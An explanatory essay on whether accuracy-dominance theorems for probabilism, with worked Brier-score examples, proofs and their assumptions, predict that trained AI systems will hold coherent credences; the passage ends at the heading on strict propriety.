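# Do accuracy-dominance results predict that capable AI systems will hold coherent credences?

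## What is the argument from accuracy to coherent AI?

Probabilism is the view in epistemology that rational degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. The accuracy argument for it rests on a mathematical result: for any degrees of confidence that break those laws, there are others that are closer to the truth however the world turns out. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) gave the argument its modern form. Joyce's conclusion is about what people ought to believe, but the same mathematics may also support a prediction about AI systems. Developers train these systems hard for performance. If breaking the laws of probability always reduces accuracy, then perhaps training will remove the violations, and highly capable systems will end up with probabilities that obey the laws.

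### Credences, penalties and dominance

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in any proposition that must be true and 0 in any proposition that cannot be true. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Credences in rain and in no rain must therefore add up to 1. The laws also imply that nobody should be more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011). A set of credences is coherent when it agrees with at least one probability distribution.

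Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1. A scoring rule measures the inaccuracy of credences by assigning a penalty once the truth is known, and a lower penalty is better. The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It takes the difference between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and sums the squares over the propositions. If it rains, the forecaster's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)², or 0.34. The table compares this pair of credences with two coherent pairs.

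| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty 0.02 lower than the forecaster's own whether or not it rains, and the forecaster can work this out without knowing the weather. The forecaster's credences are therefore accuracy-dominated, which means that another set of credences has a lower penalty in every possible world. A possible world is one way for the propositions in question to turn out true or false. No credences dominate 0.6 and 0.4, because any change that lowers the penalty on a wet day raises it on a dry one.

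Incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones. On a wet day, the forecaster with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain does far better than someone with 0.1 and 0.9, who is coherent but nearly certain of the wrong thing. Dominance guarantees only that each incoherent set has some coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible outcome. Coherence is also distinct from calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A person who announces a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of none every morning in Bergen is coherent but poorly calibrated, because it rains there far more often than that.

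### From a miser's game to a norm of accuracy

The mathematics Joyce uses is older than his argument. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, imagined a miser who receives a dollar for assigning numbers to a list of propositions and must later repay part of it, with the amount set by a rule that squares the errors, like Brier's. De Finetti proved that for every list of numbers that violates the laws of probability, there is a list that obeys them and costs less in every possible world. In Joyce's worked example, the miser reports 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation. With the Brier score averaged over the two, she repays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved her a penny either way. Under such a rule, a miser maximizes her expected payoff by reporting exactly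 her own degrees of belief, so if her reports ought to obey the laws of probability, her beliefs ought to as well.

De Finetti also argued for coherence from gambling. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by someone's stated credences, that together lose them money whatever happens. The forecaster with credences 0.7 and 0.5 would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it does not. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns a dollar whether or not it rains. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, statisticians who later extended the result to a wide class of scoring rules, credit de Finetti with showing that the gambling and scoring arguments lead to the same concept of coherence.

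Joyce thought that Dutch book arguments gave the wrong sort of reason for having coherent credences. A sure loss of money shows that incoherent credences are imprudent, but he quotes the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who held that such a loss "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". Defenders of the Dutch book replied that the lost money is a vivid sign of a deeper inconsistency in how the bettor values things. Joyce accepted that reading but found it insufficient, because it places the inconsistency in the bettor's preferences and leaves unclear what is wrong with the beliefs.

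Joyce kept de Finetti's mathematics but reinterpreted the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, which removed betting from the argument. He proposed that a rational believer is an "accuracy miser", who strives for credences that are, in her judgment, as close to the truth as possible. De Finetti could choose any scoring rule, since an ordinary miser will try to lower any penalty she faces. An accuracy miser has reason to lower a penalty only if it measures inaccuracy, so Joyce had to set conditions that any such measure must meet and then prove dominance for all the measures that meet them. He also could not assume that rational people minimize their *expected* inaccuracy, as Roger Rosenkrantz had done in a similar argument in 1981, because he held that expectations make sense only for someone whose credences are already coherent. He relied instead on the modest assumption that it is irrational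 to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate.

### The prediction about AI

Arguments like Joyce's share a form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), as revised in 2023, makes explicit. They combine conditions on the measure of accuracy with a norm of rational choice, and a theorem then yields a norm for belief. The argument about AI keeps the theorem. Where the norm of rational choice stood, it has a claim about what optimization does:

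1. Incoherent credences are accuracy-dominated.
2. Optimization for capability removes accuracy-dominated credences.
3. So capable systems will have coherent credences.

Premise 1 is a theorem. The strong version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds for every scoring rule that is continuous and strictly proper. A rule is continuous if small changes in credence never make the penalty jump. It is strictly proper if someone whose credences follow a probability distribution expects those credences, and no others, to receive the lowest penalty. The Brier score has both properties. Without them, the result can fail. For example, if the penalty for a pair of credences in rain and no rain is the sum of their absolute differences from the truth values, then the penalties on a wet day and a dry day add up to 2 for every pair. No pair, coherent or not, can then be beaten by another in both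 kinds of weather.

Unlike Premise 1, Premise 2 concerns the effects of training algorithms and engineers' choices, and no theorem about penalties entails it. People often judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, even though the dominance theorem applies to their judgments as fully as to any machine's. Probabilism is a norm for how credences ought to be, and it can be correct even if hardly anyone complies. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the corresponding point about preferences rather than credences, warning that a system won't necessarily lack a trait just because the trait leaves it open to losses.

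So three claims need separate evidence: that coherence is rational, that training rewards it, and that systems have it. Training might reward coherence too weakly to produce it, and a system might be coherent even if its training never rewarded coherence. For example, a programmer can make a system's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1 by asking a model for the first and subtracting it from 1 to get the second.

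The argument also depends on what "capability" means. Premise 1 is about a penalty for inaccuracy across a whole set of related propositions. Premise 2 is about whatever developers in fact optimize, which may be the prediction of text, the approval of human raters or the completion of tasks. The conclusion follows only if optimizing for those targets also reduces the penalty in premise 1, and this seems to be the argument's weakest point.

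### The older argument, and what accuracy would add

Writers on AI safety have long relied on a broader claim of the same form. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If the traveler will pay $50 for a taxi each time, one circuit costs $150 and ends where it began. The article generalizes that violations of coherence correspond to behavior that is plainly worse than some available alternative, and that strong and general enough optimization should be expected to eliminate such behavior. The optimizer doesn't need to know any theorem, as long as somebody, or some training signal, registers the wasted $150 as a loss.

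The Arbital article's conclusion is weaker than its title suggests. It predicts that humans will be unable to foresee any large violation of coherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. It doesn't predict perfect coherence, which would take too much computation for any real system. For example, an agent might give a lower probability when asked about a theorem alone than when asked about the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma brings a proof to mind. The article also allows exceptions, including violations that never harm the agent enough to be worth removing.

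Much of this concerns preference coherence, which means having preferences that can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The taxi story is entirely about preferences. Dutch books bear on credences, and the essay *There are no coherence theorems* notes that they place no constraint on preferences. Accuracy dominance doesn't constrain preferences either. Even if the numbered argument succeeds completely, it doesn't establish what a capable system wants, or whether it wants anything.

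An accuracy argument would remove the need for a bettor. A system loses money to a Dutch book only if it trades at its own stated odds and someone offers it the right bundle of bets. A model that only issues forecasts may never be offered those bets. An accuracy penalty requires only credences, outcomes and a score, and scores are widely used in machine learning. Developers usually pretrain a language model by lowering its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text. The accuracy version also narrows the exception for harmless violations. Under a suitable score, every incoherent set of credences incurs some avoidable penalty, although it may be as small as the 0.02 in the rain example.

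The argument suits AI better than people in one respect. Joyce had to persuade his readers that a rational believer cares about inaccuracy, whereas a training process lowers its loss because engineers built it to. In this way, a model in training is more like de Finetti's miser, who reduces any penalty she faces, than like Joyce's believer. But the loss in pretraining penalizes misjudging text, and it is a further question whether it also penalizes inaccurate credences about the world.

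Nobody appears to have published the accuracy argument as a prediction about AI, and the three numbered steps are a reconstruction. The closest published work is *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), which applies Joyce's argument directly to language models. It concludes that some models ought to have coherent credences, and treats whether any particular model does as a separate, empirical question. The paper argues that a model trained only to continue text is supposed to match that text. Since people contradict one another, such a model might well give both a proposition and its negation a credence above 0.5 without failing at its task. A model that developers have further trained for truthfulness does aim at truth, according to the paper, so the accuracy argument applies to it just as it does to humans. This conclusion does not establish premise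 2, and the point about contradictory text is a reason to doubt that pretraining alone would make premise 2 true. Other recent work still frames coherence in terms of betting. For example, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models.

### Why the answer matters

The most obvious use of the argument is forecasting. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people explain and predict one another largely by assuming some degree of rationality, and that it is unclear whether the same method works for AI. If the numbered argument is sound, an analyst can assume that the credences of a system nobody has built or tested will form a probability distribution, and reason from there. Otherwise, the analyst needs measurements of each system to justify that assumption.

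People who already ask models for probabilities have a more immediate reason to care about coherence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven leading language models for the probability of an event, and separately for component probabilities from which the same probability can be computed. In all seven models, the more the direct answer disagreed with the one computed from the components, the further the direct answer tended to be from the truth. Some of this is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The pattern is still useful because a user can check for disagreement without knowing the right answer. An incoherent model's probability also depends on how the user breaks up the question.

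That dependence would be serious in a system whose probabilities determine which actions are taken. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design from the research organization LawZero in which a predictor with no goals estimates various probabilities, including the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. The system withholds its answer when the estimated odds of harm are too far above the odds of harm from abstaining. If the predictor were incoherent, the same action might pass or fail depending on how the question was phrased. Bengio and colleagues regard a neural network's quick answers as potentially incoherent, and they propose a training objective that penalizes inconsistency directly instead of relying on general capability to prevent it. If premise 2 were true of ordinary training, much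 of that work would be unnecessary. Arbital advises against safety plans that assume an advanced agent will be coherent, unless they include further safeguards.

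## What do the accuracy-dominance theorems prove?

Later work usually starts from the version of the dominance theorem that Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). De Finetti's earlier proof covered only the Brier score. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley extended the result to many other scores, but the forecasts that escape dominance in his theorem obey the laws of probability only after a mathematical transformation, and it is hard to say what that implies about the original forecasts. Predd and colleagues need no transformation because they require the score to be strictly proper.

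### The theorem

The theorem concerns a finite list of propositions, each with a credence between 0 and 1. The list may contain a proposition without its negation, and there may be infinitely many underlying possibilities, as long as the list itself is finite. The penalty is additive, which means that each proposition receives its own penalty and the total is their sum. The scoring rule is continuous and strictly proper, and it may differ from one proposition to the next, so that errors about some matters count for more. Under these conditions:

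1. If the credences are incoherent, some coherent credences in the same propositions have a lower penalty in every possible world.
2. If the credences are coherent, every other set of credences has a higher penalty in at least one possible world.

In the terminology of Predd and colleagues, a rival set of credences strongly dominates another if it is more accurate in every world, and weakly dominates it if it is no less accurate in any world. Incoherent credences are strongly dominated, while coherent credences are not dominated in either sense. Each of two different coherent sets is therefore more accurate than the other in some world, so they can't be ranked by accuracy without knowing the facts.

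The proofs rely mainly on strict propriety, the condition that a person expects a lower penalty from reporting her actual credence than from reporting any other. Someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she announced 0.65 instead, she would expect a higher penalty, 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference rather than the squared difference, she would expect 0.48 from the honest report and only 0.47 from the exaggerated one, so she would expect to do better by misreporting. Predd and colleagues introduce the condition with these calculations, and their proof turns the increase in expected penalty from misreporting into a measure of distance. Later proofs, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drop additivity, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*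 (2021) investigates how far continuity can be weakened.

### Coherent credences as averages of worlds

The proof is geometrical. It represents each possible world as a list of truth values, with 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. For a proposition A and its negation, the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A set of credences is a list of numbers of the same length, so credences and worlds are points in the same space.

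De Finetti showed that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the worlds, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A probability distribution gives each proposition the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, so the list of probabilities is the average of the worlds, each weighted by its probability. Conversely, any such weights form a probability distribution over the worlds, so the average they produce is coherent. The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the worlds, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

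For A and not-A, the hull is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which contains all the pairs that add up to 1. The hull is different when one proposition entails another. For example, winning gold entails winning a medal, so there are three worlds for a runner: gold, a lesser medal, and nothing. The hull is then a triangle containing every pair in which the credence in gold is no higher than the credence in a medal.

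When the propositions are logically independent, every combination of truth values is possible, so the hull fills the whole space of credences and nothing is incoherent. Likewise, any number from 0 to 1 is a coherent credence in a single proposition that might be true or false. A single credence is incoherent only if it is below 1 in a proposition that must be true or above 0 in one that cannot be true. All other incoherence is a relation among several credences, so a penalty that covers only one of them cannot detect it.

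### From a score to a distance

Suppose someone has credence p in a proposition and announces x. Her expected penalty under the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − x)². The first term is the penalty she would expect if she were honest, and the second is what misreporting adds. When p is 0.6 and x is 0.65, the second term is 0.0025, which is the difference between 0.24 and 0.2425 above.

Every continuous, strictly proper score yields a quantity of this kind, called a Bregman divergence after the mathematician Lev Bregman. To construct it, let φ(x) be minus the penalty that someone with credence x expects her own credence to receive. Strict propriety makes φ a strictly convex function: its graph curves upward everywhere and lies above each of its tangent lines, except at the point of contact. The divergence of y from x is the height of the graph at y above the tangent drawn at x:

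d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

The divergence of one list of credences from another is the sum of the divergences for the separate propositions. It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. With the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x, and the formula reduces to (y − x)². With a logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, the formula gives the relative entropy used in information theory. The relative entropy of y from x generally differs from that of x from y, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense, but the proof doesn't need symmetry.

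The argument does need a link between divergence and accuracy. Predd and colleagues show that the penalty for credences f in a world w equals the divergence d(w, f) plus the penalty that a perfectly informed forecaster would receive in w. The forecaster can't change the second amount, which is zero for the Brier and logarithmic scores. Being more accurate therefore means being closer, as measured by d, to the point that represents the actual world. The correspondence also holds in the other direction. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) notes that the additive Bregman divergences are exactly the additive, continuous and strictly proper scores.

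### Moving to the nearest coherent point

Let f be an incoherent set of credences. It lies outside the hull. Let g be its projection, the point of the hull with the smallest divergence from f. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every world w:

d(w, f) ≥ d(w, g) + d(g, f)

For the Brier score, this follows from school geometry. A small step from g toward any other point of the hull cannot reduce the distance to f, because g is the hull's nearest point to f. So the angle at g between the directions of f and w is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from w to f is at least the sum of the squared distances from w to g and from g to f.

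The argument for other scores is similar. As one moves from g toward w, the divergence from f initially changes at a nonnegative rate, again because g is nearest to f. This rate works out to d(w, f) − d(g, f) − d(w, g), which gives the inequality.

Replacing f with g lowers the penalty in every world by at least d(g, f), which is greater than zero because f is outside the hull and g is in it. So g dominates f. The proof therefore identifies a specific better set of credences and gives a lower bound on the improvement.

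The other half of the theorem has a shorter proof. Suppose f is coherent and some g does at least as well in every world. If we average the penalties over the worlds, using the weights that make f a weighted average of those worlds, the average for g can't exceed the average for f. But these averages are the penalties expected under f's own probabilities, and strict propriety means that only f minimizes the expected penalty. So g must be f. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sketches a proof that avoids assuming the penalty is a sum by defining the divergence directly from expected penalties for whole sets of credences.

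Scores that can become infinite, such as the logarithmic score, need separate treatment. A forecaster with credence 0 in A and 0.5 in not-A has an infinite logarithmic penalty if A is true and a penalty of about 0.69 if A is false. The formula for the divergence fails here because φ has an infinitely steep slope at 0. Predd and colleagues first make the credences coherent using only the worlds where the penalty is finite, which gives 0 and 1 in this case. They then move the credences slightly toward the truth values in the remaining worlds. Credences of 0.01 and 0.99, for example, have a penalty of about 9.2 if A is true and 0.02 if A is false. Both penalties are lower than the original ones, so the new pair strongly dominates the old one.

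### Two worked cases

If a forecaster has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, her Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not A is true. The nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50, in either case. The reduction of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.1² + 0.1².

Projecting any pair of credences in A and not-A under the Brier score means subtracting half the excess from each if their sum is above 1, or adding half the shortfall to each if it is below 1. The gain is half the square of the excess or shortfall, whether A is true or false. The credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in the earlier rain example also add up to 1.2, so they have the same available gain of 0.02.

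Other pairs besides the projection also dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. If you draw two arcs through that point, one centered on each possible world, every point between them is closer to both worlds. These points include the projection, 0.55 and 0.45, as well as some incoherent pairs. If the forecaster at 0.6 and 0.6 moves halfway to the projection, to 0.55 and 0.55, the penalty falls to 0.505 in either world. So a forecaster can improve for certain without becoming coherent, although the halfway pair is itself accuracy-dominated.

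A coherent pair of credences dominates 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A only if its credence in A is between about 0.490 and 0.510. A coherent forecaster with credences of 0.52 and 0.48 is outside that range and receives a penalty of about 0.54 if A is false.

In the runner example, the gain can differ from world to world. Predd and colleagues compare credences of 0.95 and 0.55 with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in two events, the first of which entails the second. The table applies their numbers to the runner and adds the projection, 0.75 and 0.75.

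| Credence in gold | Credence in a medal | Penalty if gold | Penalty if a lesser medal | Penalty if no medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The projection lowers inaccuracy by 0.08 if the runner wins gold or nothing, and by 0.48 if she wins a lesser medal. Its squared distance from the original credences is 0.08, so the reduction in the first two cases is exactly the minimum the theorem guarantees. Both coherent pairs dominate the incoherent one, but neither dominates the other. The pair 0.6 and 0.9 is much more accurate than the projection if the runner comes second or third.

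### An incoherent forecaster can still win

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A. The table compares her credences with four coherent alternatives.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

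If A is true, her penalty is a tenth of that of a coherent forecaster with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The only coherent pairs that dominate hers are 0.85 and 0.15 and those very close to it. So the theorem doesn't show that coherent forecasters are more accurate as a group.

She can also win without luck. If propositions like A turn out true nine times in ten, her average penalty is 0.19, against 0.50 for the coherent forecaster who always answers 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to her projection would reduce her penalty to 0.185. In this example, knowing something about A lowers the penalty by 0.31, while becoming coherent lowers it by 0.005. Coherence constrains only how credences fit together, so the 0.5 forecaster can satisfy it without knowing anything about A.

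Not every way of becoming coherent is guaranteed to improve accuracy. The simplest way is to keep one credence and set the other to 1 minus it. If the forecaster keeps her 0.9, she moves to 0.9 and 0.1 and does worse than before if A is false. If she keeps her 0.2, she moves to 0.8 and 0.2 and does worse if A is true. Either change might be sensible if she has reason to trust one credence more than the other, but the theorem doesn't provide that reason. It guarantees an improvement only for the projection and points near it, which excludes most coherent pairs.

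Even the projection depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, the coherent pair nearest to 0.9 and 0.2 is 6/7 and 1/7, or about 0.857 and 0.143. Under the Brier score, it is 0.85 and 0.15. The logarithmic projection doesn't dominate the original pair under the Brier score, because its Brier penalty if A is false is about 1.47, more than the original 1.45. Whether a change is a sure improvement therefore depends on the penalty chosen.

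The guarantee also applies only to the total penalty across propositions. When the forecaster at 0.6 and 0.6 moves to 0.5 and 0.5 and A is true, her penalty for A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, but her penalty for not-A falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so her total falls from 0.52 to 0.50. If she were scored only on A, the move would make her score worse. This matters more for the prediction about AI than the fact that an incoherent forecaster sometimes beats a coherent one, because a developer may never add together the penalties for the propositions whose credences conflict.

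### The same boundary, a different price

De Finetti's Dutch-book theorem gives the same boundary, since credences expose a bettor to a sure loss exactly when they lie outside the hull. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, record a difference between scoring and betting that de Finetti noticed in 1981. Scoring gives a forecaster an incentive to reveal her actual probabilities, but betting does not, so the prices a bettor announces may not match her actual probabilities.

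*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, shows how the shared geometry produces the losing bets. Let c be the bettor's credences and c* their projection under the Brier score. For each proposition, a bookie sells her a ticket that pays c minus c* if the proposition is true. If the difference is negative, the bookie instead buys from her a ticket that pays its absolute value. The bettor with credence 0.6 in both A and its negation gets two tickets, one paying 10 cents if A is true and the other paying 10 cents if it is false. At her credences, each ticket is worth 6 cents, so she pays 12 cents for the pair and receives 10, losing 2 cents either way. With payouts in dollars, her loss equals the Brier gain of 0.02, and the right angle at the projection guarantees both.

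The post also states a stronger converse, that coherent credences never lead a bettor to accept bets that might lose and cannot win. This fails for credences of 0 and 1. Someone with credence 1 in A, when A might be false, considers a dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. She can lose the dollar and cannot make a profit, even though her credences may be coherent. The accuracy result has no such exception, since the second half of Predd and colleagues' theorem shows that coherent credences, including credences of 0 and 1, are not even weakly dominated.

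The larger difference is in the size of the loss. The Dutch-book theorem doesn't fix the stakes, so a bookmaker who multiplies them by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand. Comparing incoherent bettors by their losses therefore requires a limit on the stakes. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe a measure that caps each stake at 1. The largest sure loss then equals the smallest possible sum of absolute differences between the bettor's credences and a coherent set of credences. This sum is known as the Manhattan distance.

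This loss grows in proportion to the distance from coherence, whereas the guaranteed Brier gain grows with the square of the distance.

| Credences in A and not-A | Largest sure betting loss, each stake at most $1 | Guaranteed Brier gain from projecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.51, 0.51 | $0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.501, 0.501 | $0.002 | 0.000002 |

Halving the incoherence in a forecaster's credences halves the betting loss but cuts the accuracy gain from becoming coherent to a quarter. If a forecaster assigns 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation, a bookmaker can still take 2 cents on dollar stakes, but the accuracy penalty that the forecaster could avoid for certain is almost zero. This difference will matter for how much incoherence training can remove.

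The two measures can also rank possible corrections differently. By Manhattan distance, credences of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally close to the original (0.6, 0.6), and moving to either removes the sure betting loss. But only the move to (0.5, 0.5) is certain to improve accuracy, because moving to (0.6, 0.4) raises the Brier penalty from 0.52 to 0.72 if A is false. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) accepts that vulnerability to a Dutch book shows credences to be needlessly bad at guiding action, but denies that the size of the vulnerability measures how bad they are. It proposes measuring both accuracy and practical value with strictly proper scores, and shows that if the two scores are similar enough, some small move toward coherence is certain to improve both.

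## Which assumptions do the theorems need?

The theorem that Predd and colleagues proved explicitly requires a finite list of propositions and a penalty that is additive, continuous and strictly proper. Less obviously, it also requires that every possible world obey classical logic and that a person's credences not affect which world is actual. Later authors have shown that the theorem holds without some of these conditions. It depends most on strict propriety, which has also drawn the most criticism.

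Joyce's conclusion is about rationality, so he needs the conditions to hold for every reasonable measure of inaccuracy. The prediction about AI requires them to hold only for the loss functions developers use. Some serious objections to Joyce therefore don't affect the prediction, while some details that epistemologists care little about matter for it.

### Additivity

Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects that adding up the penalties for separate propositions is only one way of combining errors. Five penalties of 0.1 add up to the same total as four penalties of 0.01 and one of 0.46, so an additive rule treats the two cases as equally inaccurate. Someone who cares more about large errors could reasonably judge the second case less accurate.

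In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss describes a case that no additive rule seems to handle correctly. Alice and Darin are guessing Bob's age. Alice has credence 0.9 that he is 77 and 0.1 that he is 78, while Darin has 0.9 for 27 and 0.1 for 28. Both are incoherent, and they have the same credences in everything else, including every range of ages. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But the four propositions they disagree about are false in both cases, so the difference between their total scores under an additive rule is the same in both, and the rule can't favor Alice in one and Darin in the other.

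The dominance result holds even if the score isn't additive. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew announced a proof for all continuous, strictly proper scores. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) judged that proof deficient and gave another. Michael Nielsen found a proof by different methods at about the same time.

Pruss's proof represents each set of credences as a point whose coordinates are its penalties in each possible world. Suppose that no weighted average of the coherent points is lower than a given incoherent point in every coordinate. Then a flat surface separates the averages from the region below the incoherent point, and the tilt of that surface corresponds to a probability distribution. Under that distribution, the incoherent credences have an expected penalty no higher than that of any coherent ones, which strict propriety forbids. So some average of coherent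 points is lower than the incoherent point in every coordinate. Continuity then ensures that a single coherent set of credences has penalties no higher than the average's.

The Brier score and log loss are both additive, but log loss scores only the credence in what happened and ignores the credences in the alternatives.

### Continuity

The continuity assumption matters because there are reasons to want a score that jumps. Pruss suggests that knowledge might have special value and require a minimum credence, in which case the value of believing a truth would rise suddenly at that threshold. Being certain of a falsehood may also be especially bad.

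Some discontinuous scores still guarantee that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that beats it. For example, we can take a continuous, strictly proper score and raise the penalty to a fixed, much larger amount whenever a coherent person gives credence 0 to the outcome that occurs. This makes the score discontinuous, but the guarantee survives because there is always a coherent rival that beats the incoherent credences under the original score and has no credences of 0.

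Other jumps break the theorem. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, also by Pruss, contains an example with two possible outcomes. Restated in terms of penalties, the rule gives someone with credence 0.5 in each outcome a penalty of about 0.29 if the first occurs and 1.29 if the second does. If her credence in the second outcome is even slightly above 0.5, the two penalties are swapped. The rule is strictly proper, yet every coherent person gets a penalty of at least 1.29 in one of the two outcomes. Suppose the rule also gives some incoherent pair of credences a penalty of 0.8 whichever outcome occurs. Every coherent person expects a smaller penalty than that, about 0.79 at most. But each of them would get a larger one in one of the outcomes, so no coherent credences dominate the incoherent pair.

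The jump leaves a gap between the coherent points. Averaging the penalties on either side of it gives about 0.79 in both worlds, which would beat 0.8, but no single set of credences receives those average penalties. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* gives an exact condition for dominance. The penalties of all coherent credences, plotted as points as before, form a solid region once their weighted averages are filled in. If all the penalties are finite, dominance holds exactly when every point on the part of the region's edge that faces lower penalties has coherent points arbitrarily close to it. "Dominance holds" here means that it holds however the rule scores incoherent credences, as long as each probability distribution assigns itself a lower expected penalty than it assigns any of them. If penalties can be infinite, the expected penalty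 that a distribution assigns itself must also not jump as the distribution approaches one with an infinite penalty.

The Brier score and log loss, the two scores that matter most here, are both continuous, so neither has such a gap. Log loss is continuous because its penalty grows without limit as the credence in what happened approaches 0.

### Infinitely many propositions

A person can have credences about infinitely many propositions without infinitely many separate thoughts. For example, she might think that, for every n, the chance of a fair coin landing heads n times in a row is one half to the power n. Half of the theorem extends to such cases. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, by the philosopher Mikayla Kelley, covers countably infinite lists, whose propositions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every incoherent set of credences on such a list has a coherent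 rival that is never less accurate and is more accurate in at least one world. If the incoherent set has a finite total penalty in every world, some coherent rival is more accurate in every world. Kelley's proof requires a ceiling on the penalty for any one proposition, so it covers the Brier score but not log loss.

The other half of the theorem, that coherent credences are never dominated, can fail when there are infinitely many propositions. Suppose that someone picks a whole number, and that for every N you have credence 0 that the number is at most N. These credences are coherent, because no finite group of them violates the laws of probability. But whatever the number is, infinitely many of the propositions are true, so your Brier penalty is infinite. Someone who is certain that the number is 7 makes at most finitely many mistakes, so their penalty is always finite and their credences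 dominate yours. Coherent credences are again exactly the undominated ones if the propositions are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Walsh proved that, under the Brier score, the same is true if each proposition on the list counts half as much as the one before.

Larger collections of propositions create worse problems. Pruss proved that no strictly proper score exists when the propositions include every subset of an infinite set of worlds. There are more coherent sets of credences than ways of assigning a number to each world, so two different coherent sets must receive the same penalty in every world. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, reports another result, proved with Sven Neth, about countable lists of propositions that include every finite set of worlds. If the score is additive and the weights don't shrink toward zero, no set of credences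 has a rival that does better in every world, but everyone has a rival that is never worse and sometimes better, except someone who is certain of every detail of some world.

Kelley responds by judging credences one question at a time. For example, a person asking what a flight to Mexico costs doesn't need her credences about squirrels. On this view, credences are irrational if some alternative is sure to be more accurate on a set of propositions where accuracy is measurable, is not sure to be less accurate on any other such set, and does not have the same defect itself. Given the finite theorem and strict propriety, the credences that are irrational in this sense are exactly the incoherent ones.

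The finite theorem is enough for AI. Any incoherent set of credences, even an infinite one, has a finite subset that is incoherent, and all training sets and tests contain a finite number of scored predictions.

### Strict propriety

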